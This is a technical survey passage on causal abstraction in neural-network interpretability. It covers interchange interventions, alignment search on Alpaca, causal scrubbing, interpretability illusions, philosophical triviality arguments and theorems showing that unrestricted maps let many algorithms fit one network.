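Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention that sets the activations of one or more whole groups. The map translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, ω(i), and translates any complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, by a function τ. The condition is

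τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

One can intervene on the network, run it and use a map to translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. If the two results agree for every intervention that the map can translate, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that any alignment of this kind combines three simplifications: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The same device can therefore have several abstractions, some coarser than others. One of their examples is bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A detailed model of it has variables for every comparison, for the number being carried along, and for the list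 after each pass. Dropping the comparisons and the carried numbers leaves the successive lists. Further merging leaves only the unsorted list and the sorted one, so the model then describes only the function that bubble sort computes.

### A network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network for which the adjacent pairing is a constructive abstraction. On bits, it computes the same function as the counting network described earlier. It has two layers of four units and no biases. With ReLU as the name for the usual cut-off at zero, the units of the first layer are

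- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, so their sum is d1 = |x1 − x2|. For bits, d1 is 0 if x1 and x2 are equal and 1 if they differ. The sum of h3 and h4 is d2 = |x3 − x4|. The second layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so that

output = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2)).

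An output of zero stands for 1, and a positive output stands for 0.

| Input bits | d1 | d2 | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only x1 and x2 differ | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only x3 and x4 differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both pairs differ | 1 | 1 | 0 (cut off from −1.98) | 1 |

For bits, |d1 − d2| would be enough on its own, but the other term matters for larger numbers. The input (5, 2, 7, 6) gives d1 = 3 and d2 = 1, so the total before the last cut-off is 2 − 3.96 = −1.96. The network therefore returns 1, which is correct because both pairs are unequal, though by different amounts.

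The alignment map assigns h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 when both activations are zero and 0 otherwise. It assigns h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way and leaves out the second layer.

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but sets some of its units to the values they take on another input, the source. For example, the base (1, 1, 0, 1) gives first-layer activations of (0, 0, 0, 1) and an output of 0.01, which reads as 0. The source (1, 0, 1, 1) gives first-layer activations of (1, 0, 0, 0), and its output also reads as 0. When the researcher runs the base again with h1 and h2 taken from the source, the first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), so d1 and d2 are both 1 and the output is zero, which reads as 1.

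The algorithm predicts this. The source sets B1 to 0, the base leaves B2 at 0, and XNOR(0, 0) is 1. Neither input gives the answer 1, so the swap can't just have copied the source's answer. The prediction also holds for every other base and source, because the second layer uses only the sum of h1 and h2, which for bits is 0 exactly when B1 is 1.

The alternate pairing fails on the same network. Its first intermediate result depends on whether x1 equals x3, which holds for the input (0, 0, 0, 0) but not for (0, 0, 1, 1). Both inputs produce the first-layer activations (0, 0, 0, 0), so all later activations are the same too. As with the counting network, one hidden state would have to stand for both 1 and 0, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that the abstraction relation fails whenever this happens. This argument works because the network's first layer discards information. In networks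 that keep distinct inputs apart, some sufficiently complicated map can fit any algorithm.

### Finding variables in a trained network

Someone designed the network above to have separate units for each of the algorithm's variables, but training usually spreads several variables over the same units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as when both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm is again the adjacent pairing, with objects in place of bits. Researchers could not align the algorithm's variables with any groups of units, but they could align them after rotating the space of hidden activations.

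A small example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why rotating activations before swapping them can help. Two units store two bits along axes tilted by 20°, so each unit depends on both bits. The bits (0, 0) give the activations (0, 0), and the bits (1, 1) give about (1.28, 0.60). Replacing the first activation of (0, 0) with that of (1, 1) gives (1.28, 0), which corresponds to values of about 1.20 and 0.44 where each bit should be 0 or 1. If the activations are first rotated back by 20°, each coordinate holds one bit, and swapping a coordinate replaces only that bit.

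Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both hidden vectors, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Making the corresponding swap in the algorithm gives the output the network should produce. The search adjusts the rotation so that the network's output matches this target more often, and it doesn't change the network's weights.

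The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers calculate it on inputs they did not use in the search. When the base and the source are always the same input, the score is simply how often the network's ordinary output matches the algorithm's.

Rotations can find only variables that lie along straight directions, but some networks store information differently. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol as a vector, whose direction encoded the symbol and whose size encoded its place in the sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

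### Comparing prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to answer yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Their version of the search also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. They ran it on seven of the model's 32 layers, at each token from the start of the item's price to the end of the prompt. They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

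| Algorithm | What the experiment swaps | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Interval | The two bounds as a single item | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

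The scores have to be compared with those of the random rotations, because many swaps don't change the correct answer. The midpoint and interval algorithms score only 0.10 and 0.12 higher than random rotations, while the other two score 0.40 and 0.36 higher. The two successful algorithms are compatible, since the lower-bound algorithm is the both-bounds algorithm without the variable for the upper bound, and leaves that comparison to the output step. The lower-bound algorithm's score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy on the task because a swap sometimes puts the model into a better state than the one it reached by itself.

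The variables were complete by about layer 10 at the tokens shortly after the price, and they appeared in later layers at the last token before the answer. In successful runs, each variable occupied only 5–10% of the hidden coordinates.

A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could fit accidental features of the examples, so Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested whether their alignments carried over to new examples. An alignment learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 when tested with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. When they put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the score was 0.83, close to Alpaca's accuracy of 0.84 on those prompts. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the score was 0.71, which suggests that the model makes the same comparisons but narrowly misses the right answer.

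They also applied the search to a network of the same design with random weights, which can't do the task. In the first layer, it found alignments that scored up to 69%, little better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It even found directions that made the network output "dog" or "give". But these alignments scored zero in every transfer test. A moderate score alone is therefore weak evidence, and most of the evidence about Alpaca comes from the margin over random rotations and the success on new prompts.

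The study supports a coarse algorithm. Alpaca appears to check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then combine the results. Each comparison is a single step in this algorithm, so the experiments don't show how the model compares 3.50 with 1.30, or whether it uses the digits. Wu, Geiger and colleagues add that an algorithm with a perfect score may not be the only correct abstraction. A low score would not prove that no algorithm is present, since the search covers only linear alignments and the algorithms that researchers think to try.

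### Scrambling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which algorithm a network runs by replacing internal values in ways that should preserve performance if the hypothesis is right. The researcher first assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. The procedure then works back from the output, replacing the value passed along every connection. If the algorithm implies that a connection is irrelevant, the new value comes from a randomly chosen input. If the connection matters, the new value comes from a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as before.

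In the four-bit network, the first two bits of the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) are equal and the last two differ. Scrubbing can therefore take h1 and h2 from any input whose first two bits are equal, and h3 and h4 from any input whose last two bits differ. The output still reads as 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the replacement inputs. Unlike an interchange intervention, it never sets one of the algorithm's variables to a new value and checks the predicted consequence.

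Researchers usually score both tests by comparing only outputs, so a false hypothesis can pass. Suppose someone claims that h1 and h2 store the bits x1 and x2, and that later layers compare them. Scrubbing would leave the output unchanged, because inputs that agree on both bits produce the same h1 and h2. Interchange interventions would also give the predicted outputs, so the accuracy score would be perfect. But h1 and h2 can't store the two bits, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both set them to zero. The formal definition of abstraction does exclude this hypothesis, for the same reason it excludes the alternate pairing.

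### Checking each step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose tests that look at intermediate values directly. They take their approach from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing ordinary programs by replacing exact values with simpler ones. An analyst divides the network and a proposed program into the same number of steps, and provides translations in both directions, from activations to the program's symbols and from symbols back to activations. Four axioms must then hold on all but a small fraction of inputs:

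1. Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps, the network's translated activations match what the program has computed from the start.
2. Component equivalence: if the program performs one step on the network's translated activations, the result matches the network's translated activations after that step.
3. Prefix replaceability: if the program performs all the steps up to some point and the network finishes from the translated result, the output stays the same.
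4. Component replaceability: if the program performs a single step in the middle of the network's run, the output stays the same.

The axioms about whole prefixes are not redundant, because small errors in single steps can add up when the steps follow one another.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on the 2-SAT problem. The input is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x0 or not x1", each of which requires at least one of its two conditions to hold. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. A two-layer transformer learned to answer correctly for 99.76% of test formulas.

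In the first layer, the second condition of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first condition, which combines the two in one vector. The attention heads in the second layer read mostly from these vectors, which suggests that the first layer parses the formula into clauses. The attention patterns show little about what happens next, so Palumbo and colleagues examined the 512 units that follow the attention heads. Only 34 have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable".

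Five variables have 32 possible assignments. Each of the 34 units responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and a single strongly active unit is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable". So the network appears to try assignments and check whether any works. Efficient methods for 2-SAT avoid trying every assignment, but they are unnecessary with so few variables.

The analysts described the 34 units in two ways. In the simple description, each unit has a list of assignments and switches on if any of them satisfies the formula. The detailed description uses decision trees, because a unit sometimes becomes less active when a particular assignment satisfies the formula. The error rates below are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

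| Step of the program | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Try assignments, simple description | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Try assignments, detailed description | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Answer yes if any unit is on, after the simple description | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
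| Answer yes if any unit is on, after the detailed description | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The parsing step had no errors on the test set when "x0 or x1" counted as the same clause as "x1 or x0", which is reasonable because the order doesn't affect the answer. The evidence for the step that tries assignments is weaker. Even the detailed description gets at least one of the 34 units wrong on up to 18% of formulas.

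The simple description matches the network's outputs better than the detailed one, with an error rate of 0.3% against 1.3%, but it matches the units' actual states much less well. A description can be wrong about single units and still give the right output, because one active unit is enough for a yes. The replacement results also depend on the analysts' choice to set every "on" unit to an activation of 2, although they count a unit as on above 0.5. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changes the answer on up to 13.5% of formulas under the simple description and 24.9% under the detailed one. The evidence strongly supports the claim that the network parses clauses and then tries assignments, but the account of which unit checks which assignments is only approximate.

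### States that no input produces

All these experiments assume that a network still works in its usual way after a researcher alters its activations. Interchange interventions make this assumption somewhat safer, because the values they swap in come from a real input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast them with steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations. Steering can work by changing a quantity that has the same value on every real input. Such a quantity may be useful for controlling the network, but it plays no part in how the network normally tells inputs apart.

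The protection is incomplete, since a swapped value may never naturally occur together with the values around it. The worked example avoided this problem because the network also produces the altered first layer, (1, 0, 0, 1), on the input (1, 0, 0, 1). But suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention, including the search on Alpaca, and found that each produced states measurably different from natural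 ones.

An unnatural state can be harmless. Later layers may not depend on the unusual part, or may respond only to whether a number is positive, so that an unusual size has no effect. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small circuit in which an unnatural state produces a misleading success. The circuit answers "A" if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B states to one of the B states changes the answer to "A". However, it activates only the third unit, which no natural input activates, so the result does not show how the circuit recognises A.

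Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a search for directions can run into the same problem. In a simple example, a hidden state has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs but has no effect on anything later. The second can change the output but is zero on every input. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (−1, 0), so swapping either coordinate alone does not change the output. Swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from the first input into the second, has a different result. That component is 1/√2 for the first input and −1/√2 for the second, so the swap adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1), to (−1, 0), giving (0, 1). The difference in the first coordinate has made the second nonzero, which can change the output. A search that rewards changes in the output can therefore select the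 diagonal and mistakenly identify it as the direction that holds the variable.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in language models. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction that appeared to encode the positions of the names, in a layer that contributed almost nothing according to an earlier analysis. They also found the illusion in factual recall, which helps explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights where the model does not seem to store it. They expect the illusion to be common in the hidden units of the layers that follow attention, because many directions there have no effect on the layer's output.

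One could reply that the direction is real, because the two coordinates can be redescribed as two representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible, since nearly every such layer between two communicating parts of a network would then have to contain a pair of perfectly cancelling representations. They do not reject the search itself, and used it in the same name-completion task to find a direction that does carry the position information. They confirmed the direction's role with further experiments on the parts of the network that write and read it. That direction was in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. They argue that illusions are less likely in the residual stream, which is also where the Alpaca study made its swaps.

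Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty to the search when an altered state is far from the average of natural states with the intended variable values. On Alpaca, a small penalty made the altered states more natural without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy, so the price-comparison result doesn't depend on the most unnatural states. In an artificial task, the penalty also produced alignments that transferred better to new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well alignments transferred. However, altered states with less divergence could still activate a dormant route, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

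*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score outputs during training, flags altered activations that are far from natural ones and labels them pernicious if they also have a large effect. Its documentation cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large effects are spurious, but they did not measure that fraction. They measured how far altered states diverge from natural ones in real models, and built their harmful examples by hand. A large effect from an unusual state is a reason to investigate, but it may still come from the pathway the network normally uses.

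Geiger, Harding and Icard are more permissive. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm if an alignment, however odd, gives someone dependable control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it predicts what the network will do on untried inputs. By that stricter standard, the alignments in Alpaca have some explanatory value, because they worked with new prices and a new form of answer, but those in the untrained network have none.

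## Theorems on how many algorithms fit one network

Whether a network runs an algorithm depends partly on which alignment maps a researcher may use. Philosophers met a version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. Oron Shagrir mentions a similar claim by John Searle, that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they succeed, saying that an object runs a program means almost nothing.

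### Rocks, clocks and dials

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through Putnam's argument that a rock implements every such machine, using the example of one that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. He defines A as all the physical states the rock passes through in the odd-numbered minutes, and B as all those in the even-numbered minutes. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

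Chalmers objects that the automaton's rule has to hold in hypothetical cases too. A real implementation would go from A to B however it got into A, but the rock might have done something else if its surroundings had been slightly different. A rule also usually covers states that do not occur in a given run, and Putnam's map leaves these undefined.

These demands are easy to meet. Suppose that an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The object goes through a different series of physical states for each dial setting. The series at setting 1 can stand for the automaton's actual run. If that run leaves out some of the automaton's states, the series at setting 2 can stand for a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state has appeared. The object would then reliably make every transition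 in the automaton's rule, including those that don't occur in the actual run. Chalmers concludes that any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

His solution was to use combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of values, like the contents of a computer's memory cells. An object implements such an automaton only if it divides into corresponding parts that influence one another as the automaton's rule prescribes. For the adjacent pairing, one part would have to hold the result for the first two bits and another the result for the last two. A clock reading does not meet this requirement because it stands for the whole state at once.

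Not everyone accepts that this is enough. Curtis Brown suggests that when such automata are finite and take no input, they have trivial implementations much like those they were meant to exclude. Shagrir worries that one object could implement several automata at once. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the states of an automaton executing a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's and covers only what actually happens. Researchers can also check what a neural network would do under other conditions, by running it on other inputs and overwriting its states.

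### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

Constructive abstraction includes Chalmers's requirement, but researchers usually have to rotate a trained network's activations before they can find the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any one-to-one map on each layer instead of a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

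1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

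The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, as in interchange interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider it a stronger triviality argument than those philosophers had discussed, because it applies to a definition that already includes causes and hypothetical cases.

The four-bit function shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes this function with three hidden units and has a different hidden state for each of the sixteen inputs. Each input's number is its bits read as a binary number, so 0011 is input 3. The map gives the hidden state of input n the code (n, n, n). The first two coordinates stand for the algorithm's two intermediate results, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the intermediate results of either pairing.

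If we run the network on 0000 but take the first coordinate from 0011, the code becomes (3, 0, 0), which no input produces. To continue the run, the map has to convert this code back into a hidden state, and so far nothing determines which one. The adjacent pairing predicts an output of 1, because the first two bits of 0011 are equal and so are the last two bits of 0000. The alternate pairing predicts 0, because the first and third bits of 0011 differ while the second and fourth bits of 0000 are equal. A supporter of either pairing can therefore assign (3, 0, 0) to a hidden state from which the network gives the output that pairing predicts. Only sixteen of the 4,096 possible codes come from actual inputs, and choosing a suitable hidden state for each of the other 4,080 gives either algorithm a perfect score.

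The map must remain one-to-one, so no two codes can share a hidden state. There are always enough hidden states, because activations are continuous and a small enough change does not alter the output, which leaves infinitely many for each answer. For deeper networks, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry forward the information about earlier variables that later layers need.

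In this construction, the map does the algorithm's computation. It contains a table of what the algorithm would output for every mixture of inputs, and uses the network only to turn a chosen hidden state into an answer. If maps are unrestricted, then, finding that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network shows only that the two compute the same function. In Pylyshyn's terms, the finding establishes weak equivalence but not strong equivalence.

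The theorem does not apply to the counting network or the hand-built network of the previous section because they give some different inputs the same hidden state. Transformers are less likely to be exempt. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives every input a different hidden state. In a small trained network, they found no two identical hidden states among 1.28 million inputs.

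### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps with the same search method that researchers use for rotations, but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. They tested this on the name-completion task from the previous section, using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published versions from before and during training. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time as the first, and it uses this variable to pick a name.

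Models with random weights cannot do this task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on them at all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The search also found alignments for the two smallest models, which fail the task even after full training. On the largest model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, including before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

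A perfect score is possible here, even though the fifth condition fails, because the score counts only runs with a swap. A powerful map can learn to compute the right name from half of one sentence's re-coded state and half of another's, then produce a hidden state that makes the model output that name.

The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

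They also tested small networks on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With a non-linear map, the algorithm that makes both comparisons scored over 80% even on untrained networks. But an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step stayed near 50%, even on trained networks. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, because a map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. Only the copying algorithm's maps proved impossible to learn, though Geiger, Harding and Icard write as if this were true of the theorem's maps in general.

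### Counting the explanations of a small network

The theorem depends on very complicated maps, so simple maps might leave only one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes the XOR of two input bits.

They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, treating activations above a chosen cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading was valid if each unit's value followed from the values of the units feeding it. The circuits had 535.8 valid readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

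They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but not to one. Enumeration is impossible for large networks, but in a network larger than these, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

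These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list the full results for a second XOR network, where they tested 56 formulas for XOR and rejected 52 using interchange interventions. Of the four that passed, one computes "at least one bit is 1" and "not both bits are 1", and then checks that both statements hold. Another computes "neither bit is 1" and "both bits are 1", and checks that neither holds. These two formulas use the same units and differ only in which value is labeled 0 and which is labeled 1. The other two compute the full answer and then combine it with a redundant check. Most people would probably say these are four ways of writing the same algorithm.

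The readings of circuits are more seriously ambiguous. In one circuit of the same network, a hidden unit has its lowest activation when both bits are 1, its highest when both are 0, and something in between for the other two inputs. The unit computes "not both" if the cut-off is below the middle values and "neither" if it is above them. Both readings pass, although they disagree about the inputs 01 and 10. The number of ones, a variable with three values, would describe the unit better than either gate, but the study allowed only gates.

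Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more component. They also question whether an explanation must be unique, because it may be good enough if it helps people predict and control the network.

### Different weights for the same brackets

Attention patterns give no simpler way to identify the algorithm. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in a sequence of brackets. The brackets come in several types and must be properly nested, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A transformer can imitate this if an attention head always attends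 to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had observed heads that seemed to do so.

Wen and colleagues worked out what a two-layer transformer needs in order to be right at any length, assuming that its first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. A matched pair such as "()" never affects which brackets may come next, even if someone inserts it a million times. If each pair made a contribution to the sum that attention computes, a million copies would swamp everything else. The contributions of an opening bracket and its partner must therefore cancel. Under mild conditions, this requires the difference between their attention scores to be the same whichever later bracket the model is processing. In symbols, if a and b are the first layer's vectors for the two partners, q and r are its vectors for any two later brackets, and M is the matrix that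 turns a pair of vectors into an attention score, then

(a − b)ᵀ M (q − r) = 0.

Many settings of the weights satisfy this equation, and satisfying it is also sufficient if a suitable network follows the attention step. One solution is to give every bracket the same attention. Matched pairs then cancel, leaving a sum from the unmatched opening brackets that is enough to determine which closing bracket is allowed. No head in this solution attends specifically to the last unmatched bracket.

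Ordinary training also produces varied solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to at least 97% accuracy and found that their attention patterns were usually not stack-like. Another theorem shows that deleting parts of a large enough random transformer can make it closely approximate any given smaller one, so a single weight matrix may look random even in a network that works.

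Sutter and Méloux fitted many algorithms to one network, whereas Wen and colleagues found many networks for one function. Some of those networks may run the same algorithm if it is described coarsely enough, for instance as cancelling matched pairs and using what is left. Wen and colleagues do not claim that their theorems count against analysing a network as a whole.

### A wrong account that passes every test

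A false description can also pass because the test inputs are too limited. Consider a device with two input bits, x1 and x2. An internal variable x3 copies x1, the output copies x3, and x2 affects neither. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every test, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone now proposes that the device copies x2 to x3 and then to the output. This account gives the right value for every variable in both cases. It also holds under interventions on x3, because setting x3 to 1 makes the output 1, as the account predicts. By the formal test, the account is a valid abstraction of the device on these inputs, even though it gets the cause wrong. On the new input (1, 0), it predicts an output of 0, but the device returns 1.

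With the added condition that x1 equals x2, the account would make no false predictions but would still be wrong about which input matters. The problem extends beyond this device. For any finite set of test inputs, someone could build another device that behaves identically on all of them and differently elsewhere.

### Restricting the maps

The most common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Good evidence for this restriction comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to run a particular algorithm. The task involves three comparisons, p, q and r, and the answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)". One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then combines them. The other uses the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)", computing q and "p or r" first. Sutter and colleagues trained each network so that its second layer held the intermediate results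 of one of the algorithms, then tested the network for both algorithms.

| Algorithm built in by training | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | The same | Near 1.00 | Near 1.00 |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) | About 0.75 | Near 1.00 |
| q and (p or r) | The same | Near 1.00 | Near 1.00 |
| q and (p or r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | About 0.65 | Near 1.00 |

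In both cases, only linear maps pick out the right algorithm. On Pythia, too, the linear maps' score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say such results incline them to think that networks encode information linearly, but that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also be learning some of the task themselves.

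Researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss variables that networks store non-linearly, like the symbols in the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues. They could also still find false variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps find "parasite features", which are combinations of causally unrelated features that together behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Some tasks needed maps more flexible than pure rotations, and the added flexibility made spurious results more likely. Requiring linear maps would not have helped Méloux and colleagues either, because their readings used nothing more complicated than a cut-off on a single unit.

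Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. The penalty would count against the map in the four-bit construction, which needs a table of thousands of entries to fit an algorithm with three operations. It also fits the Pythia results, where simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so an untrained network of the same design could serve as a control. The difficulty is deciding how much complexity is too much. Researchers who debated the same question about probes never agreed on how to measure a probe's complexity.

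Newer proposals restrict maps in more specific ways. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires separate groups of variables, penalises maps that ignore real causal influences, and tests interventions on several variables at once. It acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map can still pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignments are not unique and compares networks through linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. This prevents a map from magnifying a tiny difference in activations into a variable that seems important.

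### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard would rather not restrict maps in advance, and one of their examples shows a consequence of that position. A device computes D1 = XNOR(a1, a2) and, directly from the four inputs, the answer to the whole four-bit problem, D2. Its output copies D2. The device never compares a3 with a4 separately, but XNOR(D1, D2) always equals XNOR(a3, a4). A simple one-to-one map therefore recovers both intermediate results of the adjacent pairing, XNOR(a1, a2) and XNOR(a3, a4). Changing the first result without changing the second requires replacing both the value of D1 and the rule that produces D2.

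They are inclined to say that this device implements the adjacent pairing, but the pairing explains the device's success only if it also predicts new cases. Suppose a child who sees two shapes and two faces can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. The child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. A device that has only learned the answers to particular combinations would need to learn the answers to the new ones.

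Under this standard, the false account of the copying device fails as soon as the two inputs differ, and the alignment with the untrained Pythia model fails when the names are new. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models. These variables helped them predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as price comparisons in a different currency.

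Testing a map on new inputs helps most when they differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the algorithm. The untrained Pythia model passed on new sentences and failed only on new names. In the small networks in the table, the wrong algorithm still scored nearly 100% with a non-linear map on inputs that the search had not used. Even when the new inputs do differ in this way, more than one map may work on them.

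### Several descriptions at once

Some of the algorithms that fit the same network are compatible, because descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true, as with the finer and coarser models of bubble sort. For the XOR unit with three levels of activation, "not both" and "neither" are both simplifications of the number of ones in the input, so a description that includes that number resolves the disagreement between them.

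Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations can coexist in this way, but they tried to keep the level of detail fixed so that the remaining explanations would conflict. They compare such conflicts to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If two algorithms are related in the same way, more experiments will not settle which one the network runs.

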